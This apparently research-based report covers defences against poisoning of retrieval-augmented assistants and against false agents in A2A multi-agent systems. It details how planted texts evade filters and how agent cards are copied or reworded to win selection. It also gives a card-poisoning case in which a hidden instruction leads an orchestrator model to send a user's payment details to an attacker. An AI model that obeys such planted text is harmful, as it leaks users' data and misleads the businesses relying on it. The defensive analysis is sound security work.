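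The clustering filters held up better because they rely on the similarity of the five planted texts, which remain similar after the question is deleted. An attacker can remove that clue too by planting only one text. Clustering can also leave the model with no retrieved text. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's published code on the top five texts, all five were planted for 86 of the 100 questions, and the filter returned no text for 84. The filter would still score as near-perfect on a measure of how many planted texts it removed.

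Munir and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own system, TRIS, which removes texts whose opening nearly repeats the question. An attacker who reworded the question could evade this check and still rank almost as high. The standard attack succeeded against TRIS on 3% of Natural Questions targets, while an attack designed around its checks succeeded on 32%. Comparing each text with the model's own knowledge cut the 32% to 15% but took 16 to 19 seconds per question.

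### A good ranking with a useless threshold

Researchers often summarise a filter's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of planted texts caught against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted text gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means every planted text ranks above every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

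AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while a filter compares each score with a fixed threshold. Suppose three clean texts score 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and two planted texts score 0.10 and 0.30. Both planted texts score higher than every clean text, so AUROC is 1. But a filter that blocks texts scoring above 0.50 catches neither planted text.

Kumar and Sahaym trained a filter that learned to treat short texts as suspicious. On a store of medical abstracts, the planted texts were shorter than the genuine ones, and the filter initially missed none. Kumar and Sahaym then padded the planted texts to a normal length with shuffled words, which lowered their scores, and the filter missed 98.6% of them at its usual threshold. Its AUROC was still 0.953 because most planted texts ranked above the clean ones. With a threshold that removed 5% of the clean texts, it would have missed 32.1% of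 the planted texts.

A company could partly repair such a filter by resetting its threshold. That wouldn't restore RAGuard's performance, because its ranking of the texts became much worse without the question, and its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. Even with a threshold that removed 5% of the clean texts, its miss rate would have risen from 21.6% to 79.6%.

Lowering a filter's threshold too far can reduce accuracy. The filter *FilterRAG* compares the words of a retrieved text with those of the question and answer. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that lowering FilterRAG's similarity threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 reduced attack success on MS-MARCO and improved accuracy. Below 0.6, attack success continued to fall, but so did accuracy.

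Kumar and Sahaym recommend that researchers report both kinds of error at the threshold they would actually use. They also recommend removing at least two giveaways separately in tests, because the one that matters most varies. In their tests, it was text length in the medical store and the presence of the question in the financial one.

### Limits of the preprint

The RAGuard figures come from Kumar and Sahaym's own reimplementation, which missed 19.1% of the planted texts even when the texts included the question, compared with 3.8% in the original paper. They used a different retriever and a much smaller store, so removing the question might have reduced the original software's detection rate by less. The comparison between texts with and without the question is more reliable than either miss rate alone, because nothing else changed.

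The tests are small, with one retriever, 40 evaluation questions per store, and stores of 21,000 to 34,000 documents. In a store of millions, fewer of the shortened texts would reach the model, as happened when Zou and colleagues left the question out of the false passages they planted.

Three of the four stores contained planted texts that Kumar and Sahaym generated from templates, which may be easier to detect than an attacker's writing. They used two measures of how a text was constructed: whether it contains the question and whether its length is normal. These measures predicted which stores' planted texts would be easy for filters to detect, but they were much less useful for individual filters, where they predicted the wrong direction in 40 of 90 cases.

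The preprint corrects an error in an earlier draft that made one defence appear to block most clean texts. Kumar and Sahaym don't offer their own filter as a solution, because an attacker who tailored texts to it got 97.7% of them through. This preprint and the other RAGuard defence both have a first author named Pushkal Kumar, so there may be an interest in a competing method. That would not affect the survey's main counts, which other researchers can check against the published papers.

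### Five thousand blocked texts a day

Even a filter that performs as advertised can be costly. Suppose the furniture maker's assistant retrieves 100,000 texts a day, counting repeats, and 10 of them are poisoned. A filter detects 97% of poisoned texts and has a false-positive rate of 5%. On an average day, it

- catches 0.97 × 10 = 9.7 poisoned texts;
- blocks 0.05 × 99,990 ≈ 5,000 clean texts.

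Only about 1 in 500 blocked texts is poisoned. At one minute per text, an employee would need more than 80 hours to check the day's blocked texts. For half of the blocked texts to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, far below any rate that Cheng and colleagues report for RAGuard.

The company could let the filter discard texts without review, but users would then lose evidence. The assistant answers 20,000 questions a day, using five texts for each. If the filter's errors fall at random, about 23% of those questions lose at least one clean text. Often another text will contain the same information, but when the blocked text is the only current page with the supplier's account number, the clerk gets no answer or an outdated one.

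If attackers learn to avoid detection, the filter would still block about 5,000 clean texts. With a miss rate of 0.763, it would catch only two or three of the ten poisoned ones.

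## Recording where documents come from and how far to trust them

Filters classify a text by its wording, which the attacker chooses. Xu and colleagues recommend that defences depend less on whether a text looks abnormal and more on other evidence, including where it came from. An attacker can copy the style of a genuine supplier notice, but the company's own software can record which account uploaded the fake and when.

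### What a provenance record contains

The retriever returns chunks, so each chunk in the document store needs its own record. The table shows an invented example record for the chunk with the timber supplier's bank details.

| Field | Example | Use after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Company wiki, supplier page | Shows whose editing rules applied |
| Author | Login of a purchasing employee | Gives investigators an account to check |
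| Version | Edit 14, 3 March, 10:42 | Lets them restore the earlier text |
| Ingestion route | Wiki connector, extractor, splitter | Leads to other texts that arrived the same way |
| Hash | Fingerprint of the chunk's characters | Reveals later changes to the text |
| Signature | Wiki server's signature over the other fields | Reveals later changes to the record |

A hash is a short string that software computes from a text. Changing a single character produces a different hash.

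The company's systems should fill in these fields themselves. Kumar and Sahaym assume in their threat model that the attacker controls all the information a document contains about itself, so their filter ignores it. The company's systems can record a PDF's author property or an email's sender name only as a claim, alongside the account or mail server that delivered the text.

### What a signature proves

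To sign a text, software combines the text's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since.

A signature does not prove that the text is true. If the wiki server signs every page when someone saves it, an attacker with a stolen password gets a valid signature on a false account number, and so does an honest employee who mistypes a digit.

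A signature also doesn't show that a text is current. After the supplier changes banks, last year's page still passes the signature check, and an attacker could put it back into the store. So the company also has to compare version numbers or set expiry dates.

A Content Credential is a signed list of statements about who made a file and how they edited it, tied to the file by a hash. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe and Microsoft, maintains the standard. When someone builds a new file from older ones, the new credential can list the older files as ingredients. The standard is mainly for images, video and audio, but it also supports PDFs. Software can check that a credential is intact and belongs to the file, but this doesn't show whether the content is accurate.

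Few of the furniture maker's invoices and emails would carry such a credential, so the company could not treat a missing one as a warning sign. It would gain more from signing its own records as documents arrive.

### Where the record gets lost

A publisher's signature covers the original file. After the ingestion software extracts the text and splits it into chunks, no chunk matches the signed hash. The software therefore has to check the signature before extraction and save the result.

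The company can then protect the chunks with a hash tree. Its software hashes each chunk, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash remains, which it signs. For a document of 1,024 chunks, checking one chunk requires that chunk and ten hashes, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The signature then proves that the company's software derived the chunk from a particular file.

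Summaries are harder to trace. Suppose an assistant summarises nine finance records and one outside email about a supplier. The system needs to record all ten sources, because the supplier's account number may come from the email alone. A cautious system would give the whole summary the trust level of its least trusted source, but over time that would leave many useful summaries at the lowest level.

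People can also break the link between a text and its source without noticing. If an employee pastes the summary into the wiki, the wiki records her as the author, and the history no longer shows that the text came from the email. In Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word, the new report similarly carried hidden instructions from an outside file under the user's own name.

Re-indexing can also make retrieved text harder to trace. When a company switches to a new embedding model, it computes new vectors and often splits the documents again. If the new chunks get new identifiers, last month's logs refer to chunks that no longer exist. The company can avoid this by basing identifiers on the document, version and hash, and by keeping the old versions, though this takes more storage.

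### D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers

Xu and colleagues list two provenance schemes among the few defences that focus mainly on the integrity of the store. D-RAG decentralises provenance and access control. *Proof-Carrying Answers* attaches cryptographic provenance to the path from the evidence to the answer, so the record covers more than the stored documents.

Decentralised records make it harder for one administrator to rewrite a document's history unnoticed. This could help the furniture maker and its suppliers if they shared a document store that none of them wanted another to control. Within a single company, a log that administrators can add to but not edit would be simpler and give much of the same protection. Neither scheme can show that the supplier's notice was true when someone first wrote it.

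### Fixed tiers and agreement between sources

Provenance identifies the source of a text, but the company still has to decide how much to rely on that source. For example, an administrator can assign each source to a fixed tier, with approved finance records at the top, the wiki below them and outside email at the bottom.

The retriever's score can be multiplied by a weight set for each tier. In the earlier example, where the retriever returns three texts, the genuine texts scored 0.82, 0.79 and 0.74, and the planted text scored 0.90. If the planted text is an outside email and that tier has a weight of 0.8, its score drops to 0.72 and it misses the top three. With a weight of 0.9, it scores 0.81 and takes second place. For important facts, a firm rule is safer, such as accepting bank details only from approved finance records.

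Fixed tiers are easy to explain and don't change when an attacker uploads more documents. But giving a supplier a single tier is too coarse, because its emails are a good source for delivery dates and a risky one for new bank details.

Another approach estimates each source's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. The software gives all sources equal weight and takes a weighted vote on each question. It then sets each source's weight to the share of questions on which its answer matched the winning one, and repeats the voting and reweighting until the weights settle. RA-RAG, which Kumar and Sahaym list among defences that estimate source reliability in advance, follows this general approach.

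Suppose three honest sources and one false one answer ten questions, and the false source gives false answers to two of them. The honest sources win every vote and keep a weight of 1, while the false one drops to 0.8. If the attacker runs four false sources instead, they win both disputed votes by 4 to 3. Their weights stay at 1 and the honest sources drop to 0.8, so the attacker's lead grows to 4 to 2.4 in the next vote on those questions.

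Agreement between sources is good evidence only when the sources are independent. Ten web pages that copy one press release count as one source, even if they have ten owners. Comparing new claims with old ones can also help. According to Xu and colleagues, RAGShield checks numerical claims across sources and over time. It might detect a changed account number, but a genuine change of bank would look the same as a fraudulent one.

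### Learning trust from corrections

A company can also learn from cases in which someone has checked whether a source was right. A simple model treats the source's reliability as an unknown number between 0 and 1. Before any evidence, it considers every value equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After r correct statements and w wrong ones, the reliability follows a Beta distribution with the mean

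trust = (r + 1) / (r + w + 2).

| Source | Right | Wrong | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and unknown | 0 | 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Established | 18 | 2 | 19/22 ≈ 0.86 |
| The established source after five lies | 18 | 7 | 19/27 ≈ 0.70 |
| New, with two true statements | 2 | 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

If an attacker takes over the established source and tells five lies, the source's trust score falls only from 0.86 to 0.70. That is still well above the 0.50 given to a new, honest source, and the score would drop below 0.50 only after 17 lies. A lie lowers the score only after someone discovers it, so the clerk may pay the wrong account before the score changes.

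This formula makes it easy to get high scores for fake sources. An attacker could open ten accounts, post two true statements from each, and have ten sources, each with a mean of 0.75. The mean is high because it doesn't reflect how little evidence there is.

The company could instead score each source by a lower estimate, a value that the source's reliability exceeds with 95% probability. The established source would then score about 0.73 and each fake account 0.37. However, an honest new supplier would start at 0.05 and need nine correct statements in a row to overtake the established source, so an assistant might ignore the supplier's first notices even when nobody else had the information.

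Another remedy is to give old evidence less weight. In a scoring rule by Kumar and Sahaym, each new ruling on a source's texts shrinks the stored evidence of clean texts by 2% and that of poisoned texts by 0.5%, so evidence of poisoning lasts longer. The rule uses this stored evidence to multiply the odds that a new text from the source is poisoned by between 0.25 and 20. If the filter alone puts the probability of poisoning at 50%, an excellent source record lowers it to 20%, and a very poor one raises it to about 95%.

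The limit of 0.25 keeps a good reputation from excusing everything, but the simulation shows how much damage a trusted source could still do after a takeover. A source with a long clean record had to supply 19 poisoned texts in a row, all discovered, before its trust fell to that of an unknown source. This assumes that 34.3% of texts are poisoned to begin with, the share in the filter's training data. If the starting assumption is 5%, three poisoned texts are enough.

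With the lower assumption, the scoring system catches a hijacked source sooner, but fewer mistaken rulings are enough to discredit an honest one. An honest source scored below an unknown one if about 1.3% of the rulings wrongly classified its texts as poisoned, compared with about 11.5% with the higher assumption. An attacker who can file false complaints could therefore use the scoring system to discredit an honest source.

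These figures describe the scoring rule and don't show that it stops attacks. In the main tests, knowing a text's source was enough to tell whether it was poisoned, so Kumar and Sahaym do not claim that trust improved detection. They rely on the login system to stop one attacker from posing as many sources, and they did not test whether the rule can tell a planted text from a legitimate correction.

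A company can reduce the risk from account takeovers without a better formula for scoring trust. It can suspend an account's trust score after a suspicious login, and require a second employee to approve changes to bank details regardless of the author's score.

### Restricting what each search can reach

Permission-aware retrieval, which returns only texts the user is allowed to open, limits how many people a planted text can reach. Mu and colleagues include dynamic access control among the defences that protect a system's input. The company can apply the permissions before or after ranking the texts, and both choices have drawbacks.

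If the software ranks texts before removing those the clerk isn't allowed to read, it may have too few left. If she is allowed to read 10% of the store, and those texts are spread evenly through the ranking, the software has to fetch 50 texts on average to get five she can read.

Applying permissions during the search avoids this waste. But large stores usually find close vectors by following links between neighbours, without comparing the question with every text. If the clerk isn't allowed to open most of the neighbours, the search may take longer or miss relevant texts.

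The software also needs current permissions. Checking them with the wiki, file server and mail system for every question adds delay. Using a stored copy is faster, but an employee who has left the finance team could still retrieve its documents until the copy is updated.

Some systems need more detailed checks. Xu and colleagues say AC-RAG applies fine-grained authorisation to retrieved knowledge. Retrieval Pivot checks permission at every step through a graph of linked records, because a document that a user may read can link to a restricted one. None of these checks would have stopped the false report in the ConfusedPilot test, because the saleswoman who wrote it gave the director permission to read it.

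Separate indexes for internal and external text only partly solve that problem. The furniture maker could put emails, customer tickets, web pages and news feeds in a separate index and limit them to one of the five places in the model's context. An outsider could then no longer fill the context with planted texts. But a single CorruptRAG text among five was usually enough to change the answer, so even one place may be too many for questions about bank details. The assistant could search only the internal index for those questions.

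This approach requires a second search and gives worse answers when the best evidence comes from outside the company. If the supplier sends two emails about a delayed delivery, the limit may exclude the more recent one. When staff save an email attachment to a shared folder, the connector will index it as internal unless its record still shows that it arrived by email. The saleswoman's report would count as internal from the start because she was an employee.

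### Tracing a wrong answer with RAGForensics

Suppose the supplier complains that it has not been paid, and the company finds that its assistant gave the clerk a false account number. If the assistant logged which chunks it retrieved for her, investigators can start with those. They still need to find any other planted texts that the assistant would retrieve once they delete the first ones.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced RAGForensics, a system that traces a wrong answer back to the poisoned texts that caused it. It takes the user's question and the reported wrong answer, and retrieves the k best texts again. A language model, told to ignore its own background knowledge, then judges whether each text led to that answer. The system sets aside the flagged texts and repeats the search until it has k unflagged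 ones.

With k = 3, the first search might return two planted texts and the genuine supplier details. After the system sets the planted texts aside, the second search returns the supplier details, an invoice and a third planted text. After the system sets that text aside too, the third search returns the supplier details, the invoice and a genuine email, and the process stops. If investigators had deleted only the two planted texts retrieved for the original answer, the third would have replaced one of them.

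RAGForensics requires access to the store and must be able to query the retriever and a language model, but it does not need their internal parameters. Zhang and colleagues tested it against three attacks on three collections of questions and designed two more attacks to evade it. According to Kumar and Sahaym's survey, the tests used 50 target questions per collection.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) independently tested RAGForensics in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* and measured a detection rate of 85% to 99%. They ran their own version of it with three small open models and PoisonedRAG's texts. This version took about 5 to 17 seconds per question. A stronger judging model might do better.

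### RAGOrigin's three signals

A team with most of the same researchers later found that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the connection between a planted text and the wrong answer. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) proposed RAGOrigin, which tests how the texts affect the answer.

RAGOrigin first sorts the store by similarity to the reported question and divides the sorted texts into blocks of k. The model then answers the question using one block at a time. The search moves down the ranking until enough blocks no longer produce the wrong answer, which narrows millions of texts to a short list of suspects.

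Each suspect then gets three scores:

- how close its vector is to the question's vector;
- how well its meaning matches the question;
- how strongly it pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale and averages them. A clustering algorithm then separates the suspect texts into poisoned and harmless ones, so investigators don't need to know how many texts the attacker planted or choose a threshold.

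Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on seven collections, one with 16.7 million texts, and against 15 attacks, three of them designed to evade it. They also tested it with several attackers targeting the same system, changes to the document store, and unreliable user reports. They report high accuracy, with few poisoned texts missed and few clean ones wrongly flagged.

The planted texts may have made RAGOrigin's task easier. Kumar and Sahaym examined 500 PoisonedRAG texts from RAGOrigin's tests and found the target question in all of them, but in none of 9,500 clean texts. Repeating the question raises a text's similarity to it, and two of RAGOrigin's three scores measure that similarity. The third score should depend less on the repeated question, and the other attacks provide some further evidence. A test with the question removed would show how much RAGOrigin relies on it.

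Both tracing methods start from an answer that someone has reported as wrong. If the report is mistaken, the methods may identify genuine text that produced a correct answer. An attacker could deliberately report the supplier's real account number as false so that the company deletes the page containing it. Someone therefore has to confirm the correct answer with the supplier before removing anything.

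### Looking for influential words before anyone complains

Chen, Chen and colleagues propose TRACE, a system that works without waiting for a complaint. It looks for a word or phrase that appears in several retrieved texts and strongly influences the model in each, because this may be the attacker's chosen answer.

TRACE measures the influence of each token, represented by a vector xᵢ, on a fixed opening y such as "Yes, the answer is:". The measure is

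Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇_{xᵢ} log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖₂,

which shows how much a small change to that token's vector would change the probability of the opening. In the main tests, TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each text, after excluding punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring ones into phrases. If a phrase recurs in enough texts, TRACE measures which tokens most influence the model to produce that phrase. It raises an alarm if the same tokens recur again.

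Chen and colleagues tested TRACE with six small open models on three collections, planting five texts per question and retrieving five. The most sensitive setting detected over 90% of attacks in nearly all cases. A balanced setting detected more than 80%, with false alarms on about 13% of clean questions. The strictest setting reduced false alarms to 7.7%, which would still produce about 1,500 a day in a system handling 20,000 daily questions. The researchers recommend TRACE only as a first check before further investigation.

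In the comparison with RAGForensics, TRACE was faster and detected 95% to 100% of attacks, but it used its most sensitive setting. The comparison also left out false alarms, so it does not show which method a company should prefer.

TRACE can also raise a false alarm when clean documents agree. In 17 sets of clean texts where at least three passages supported the correct answer, the false-positive rate rose from 13% to 39%. The sample is small, but the problem would be common in a company where a dozen invoices give the same account number. If an attacker plants only one text, TRACE has no repetition to detect. The method also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which providers of closed models usually don't expose.

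### What to log

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin can work from a question and a wrong answer, but both search the store as it is during the investigation. An attacker might delete the planted notice after the payment goes through, leaving neither method anything to find. For each answer, the company should therefore log:

- the time, the user, and the question as the system rewrote it for the search;
- the identifier, version and hash of each retrieved chunk;
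- the model, the system prompt and the final answer.

It also has to keep the old versions of documents that the log refers to. The supplier may not complain for a month or more, so a log that expires after a week would be useless. Keeping the log longer adds risk because it collects employees' questions and confidential answers in one place, so it needs strict access controls.

Once investigators identify the planted chunk, its provenance record shows which account uploaded it and what route it took. They can then check other texts from that account and use the log to find every employee whose answers drew on them.

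## How a false agent gets chosen

Whoever runs an agent writes its agent card, whereas a company's own systems can write a document's provenance record. Suppose the furniture maker asks its assistant to book a lorry for 40 tables. The assistant, acting as the orchestrator, finds several haulage agents over A2A and has to pick one before any of them has done any work, so it has little information about them except what their owners have written.

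### From address to task

A2A does not prescribe how the assistant finds the agents. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) explain in *We Have All the Cards* that an administrator can enter the addresses by hand, a registry of agents can supply them, or the assistant can look for a card at a standard location on a provider's web domain. The assistant then fetches each card, puts its free text into a model's context, selects an agent and sends it the task.

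| Step | What software can verify | What remains a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain an address | Who supplied it | That it belongs to the haulier |
| Fetch the card | That the server controls the domain, nobody changed the card on the way, and the required fields are present | Everything written in those fields |
| Put the text into the context | Nothing | The agent's name, description, skills and provider |
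| Select an agent | Nothing new | That the agent can do the job |
| Send the task | That the server controls the address in the card | That the haulier runs this server |

HTTPS, the protocol for encrypted web connections, provides the checks on the server. An HTTPS certificate shows that a server controls a domain name, and a fraudster can get a valid certificate for any domain they register.

Version 1.0 of A2A defines 14 fields for an agent card and requires eight of them. The name of the organisation behind the agent is free text, as are the description and the skills. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* compares the card to a business card, because anyone can print one that says "doctor". A card can also state how callers must authenticate. This requirement protects the haulier's agent from unknown callers, but it gives the assistant no proof of who runs that agent.

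Many agent cards would fail a format check. Lane, who built a directory of them, concluded in his 2026 article *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* that most published cards do not follow the A2A standard.

### Four kinds of false agent

An attacker who wants the furniture maker's delivery details, or its payment, can exploit these unverified claims in several ways:

- A copied identity reuses the genuine haulier's card with a different address in it. Every word of the description can match the original.
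- A look-alike name differs from the genuine one by a letter, or has a Cyrillic character that looks the same as a Latin one.
- On a compromised genuine domain, the attacker has broken into the haulier's web server and replaced the card. The address and certificate are the real ones, so the card also gets past a list of approved domains.
- An honestly named agent with false skills belongs to the company on its card, but it can't do what the card promises or does something else as well.

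If the haulier confirmed its agent's address when it signed the contract, checking against that address exposes a copied identity or a look-alike name, but not a compromised domain. A signature can help with a compromised domain, unless the attacker got the signing key along with the web server. An agent that lists false skills passes both identity checks.

### Wording that wins the task

The attacker also needs the model to choose the false agent. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of an agent card affects that choice. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini Pro a list of agent cards that included two versions of a ticketing agent, along with requests for plane tickets drawn from a set of 106.

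When two versions had names with the same meaning but one name was three times as long, the models chose the shorter name 96.7% of the time. When one version's description was repeated three times, they chose that version 89.6% of the time. They chose a description with a positive tone over a negative one about 98% of the time. Few real agents would have a negative description, but even when two descriptions had a similar tone, the models chose the more positive one 84% of the time.

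The tests covered one kind of task, and Qiao and colleagues do not mention varying the order of the cards, which can also affect a model's choice. Even so, the differences are large, and none of the cards needed an instruction that a filter might catch. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* demonstrates a similar attack, in which a compromised agent exaggerates its abilities in its card to be chosen for every task.

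Other attacks, known as card poisoning, put instructions in the card. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates one with a hotel booking. The orchestrator fetches and stores the cards of all its remote agents before any user makes a request. The description in one card contains a hostile instruction. A user then asks for a room and supplies a name, travel dates and payment card details.

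To plan the booking, the orchestrator gives its model the request, all the stored cards and a list of tools. One of the tools can send data to any web address. The model first sends the full booking details to the attacker's address, then delegates the task to the hotel agent as usual. The user gets a normal booking and so has no reason to complain.

The model reads all the stored cards together, so a poisoned card could take effect even when the orchestrator chooses a different agent. Keysight, which sells a product that simulates this attack, gives no success rate, so its demonstration shows only that the attack is possible.

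Where the software puts the card's text also matters. *One Agent to Rule Them All*, a talk on hijacking A2A systems, warns about orchestrators that insert that text into their own instructions. The model would then give an outsider's text the priority meant for the developer's instructions.

### A2ASecBench and blind guessing

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail to pick the genuine card from a set of near-copies. The researchers generated a card, made ten altered versions, and asked a model to choose one card for the task. Each version had one small change, such as a Cyrillic letter in the name, an extra domain at the end of the address, or a version number raised by one. The attack counted as successful if the model did not identify the genuine card.

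Across five models, the attack's average success rate was 82.0% for travel, 81.6% for healthcare and 82.8% for finance. But a model choosing at random from one genuine card and ten copies would pick a copy about 91% of the time. When Li and colleagues varied the number of copies, the measured rates stayed close to what random choice would produce.

| Altered copies | Measured success rate | Expected from guessing |
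|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |

The rates therefore depend heavily on how many copies the attacker gets into the list, and they can't be used to predict how often a single false haulier would win the furniture maker's booking. Judging by the rates, though, the models seem hardly able to tell false cards from genuine ones. With some changes, nobody could, because a card numbered 1.0.1 looks as genuine as one numbered 1.0.0.

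The benchmark includes a second discovery prompt with an instruction to reject cards that have invalid signatures or certificates. A model given only a card's text can't do those checks reliably, so ordinary software has to do them first and remove the cards that fail.

A second attack in the benchmark, capability cloaking, uses agents that do something other than what their cards declare. The researchers placed one such agent in an otherwise honest system built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and told it to invent its answers, multiply all numbers by a factor between 100 and 1,000, and label the output as fabricated. The system did not detect the agent in any of the three fields, so the attack's success rate was 100%. The system's score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

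The test system was a set of official A2A samples adapted to each field. The 100% figure shows that these samples don't compare an agent's behaviour with its card. A company that checked results, for example by rejecting a delivery quote 100 times the usual price, might do better.

Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar also studied card poisoning in 2026. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, the altered cards in that study redirected orchestrators to addresses the attacker controlled, and the study compared ways to detect such cards in a controlled setting. Their summary includes no success rate to compare with the A2ASecBench figures. The two studies also measure different outcomes, and choosing the wrong card from a list is a less serious failure than sending a task to an attacker.

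### 310 cards from 36.1 million domains

All these experiments used cards that researchers wrote or altered. To find out what real cards contain, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for one on each of 36.1 million web domains from a public web crawl in March 2026. They found 310 distinct cards with all the required fields, or about one for every 116,000 domains. The search could not reach agents inside company networks or in private registries, so it is weak evidence of how widely companies use A2A internally.

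Two annotators independently labelled each of the 310 cards as benign, suspicious or malicious, and agreed on 300. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two people always agree, was 0.804. All ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious, and the annotators settled them by discussion. The final count was 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

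The malicious card belonged to Einstein, an agent for cryptocurrency analysis. Its marketing claims included a sentence saying that Einstein should be the top recommendation whenever someone asks for such a tool. The companies in Microsoft's report used a similar tactic when they tried to get assistants to remember them as trusted sources. The annotators judged only the text of the cards, so neither a malicious nor a benign label shows how an agent actually behaves.

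### Ten ways to manipulate a card

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues used these cards and earlier research on prompt injection to define ten classes of attack, in three groups.

Some attacks manipulate the selection:

- Indirect injection puts an explicit command to the orchestrator in the card.
- Ranking manipulation relies on exaggerated claims and unsupported figures, as in Einstein's card.
- Evaluator manipulation addresses the software that checks cards and asks it for a favourable verdict.

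Others misrepresent what the agent can do:

- Skill deception advertises skills that are misleading or false.
- Skill chaining lists skills that look harmless separately but are dangerous in combination.
- Out-of-context skills don't fit the agent's stated purpose, such as cryptocurrency transfers by a weather agent.

The remaining attacks help a card evade detection:

- Unicode tricks disguise text with look-alike or invisible characters.
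- Context pollution buries hostile text in a large amount of harmless text.
- A URL pivot sends the orchestrator to a deceptive address.
- Metadata gaps exploit missing or contradictory fields.

An attacker can combine several of these in one card, for instance by advertising a false skill and also asking the checking software to approve it.

### How SECCARD checks a card

SECCARD, the validator that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built, checks a card before the orchestrator's model reads it. Its first layer rejects cards that lack a required field.

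The next check uses fixed rules. It replaces look-alike characters with ordinary ones and searches for commands, superlatives, references to risky actions, suspicious addresses, hidden characters and very long descriptions. It also measures how much wording the skills share with the agent's description. Each finding adds points to the card's score. A card counts as malicious at 8 points or more, suspicious at 3 to 7, and benign below 3.

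Finally, a separate language model judges the meaning of the text. This judge has no tools or memory, so a manipulative card can change its verdict but can't make it take any other action. The rules rated Einstein's card only as suspicious because it read like ordinary advertising. The judging models detected the attempt to influence the choice and rated the card malicious.

The judge receives at most 6 KB of a card's text, which is enough for over 95% of the real cards. If the orchestrator reads the whole card, an attacker could place hostile text beyond that limit. The rule against very long descriptions might catch this.

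### The choice of judge

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine models as the judge on three sets of cards. The first set was the 310 real cards, 28 of which the annotators had labelled suspicious or malicious. For the second, the researchers altered 60 benign real cards, making ten versions of each, one for every class of attack. The third was 260 hostile cards written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because it contained no harmless cards, it can be used to measure recall, the share of hostile cards that the judge caught, but not the false-positive rate.

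| Judge | Real cards: recall | Real cards: false positives | Altered cards: recall | Altered cards: false positives | Synthetic cards: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
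| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

GPT-5.5 achieved the best result, 97.0% recall with 1.7% false positives, on the altered cards. The 1.7% is one card out of 60, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. Among the real cards, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 that the annotators distrusted, but also 14 of the 282 benign ones, so more than a third of these warnings were false.

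Mistral Nemo's recall falls from 96.4% on the real cards to 33.7% on the altered ones partly because the scoring rules differ. On the real cards, labeling a malicious card either "suspicious" or "malicious" counted as a catch. In the other two sets, labeling it "suspicious" counted as a miss. A company that sends every suspicious card to a person for review would therefore miss fewer attacks than those columns indicate.

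Recall also varied by class of attack. On the synthetic cards, GPT-5.5 caught every indirect injection, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4-mini each caught 97%. GPT-5.5 caught 86% of the ranking manipulations, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 57%, and GPT-5.4-mini caught 31%. Ranking manipulation, the method used in the only malicious card found on the web, is hard to judge because most companies praise their own services.

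These rates describe the judge alone, without the fixed rules. They don't show whether an orchestrator would have selected the agents whose cards the judge missed. The attackers in the tests also did not revise their cards in response to the verdicts. A real attacker could run a public model as a judge and reword a card until it passed, much as Kumar and Sahaym got most of their tailored texts past their own document filter.

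The furniture maker may not need an automated judge. If it deals with a dozen hauliers, an employee can read each card once, confirm the address by phone and enter it in the assistant's settings. The assistant would then ignore agents that nobody has approved. But the company could no longer find new hauliers automatically, which is the main purpose of open discovery.

### What a signed card leaves open

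A2A lets a provider sign its card but doesn't require it. If the assistant knows the haulier's public key, it can reject a copied card with a changed address, or a card that an attacker without the signing key has put on the haulier's server.

A signature doesn't make what a card says true, because the software that checks the signature never tests the skills the card claims. Suppose a haulier with two vans signs a card that offers next-day delivery of 40 tables anywhere in the country. The signature is valid because the haulier wrote the claim. Einstein's owner could also sign its card, including the sentence about the top recommendation, and that signature would be valid too. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues therefore treat signatures as a complement to SECCARD, which examines what the card claims.

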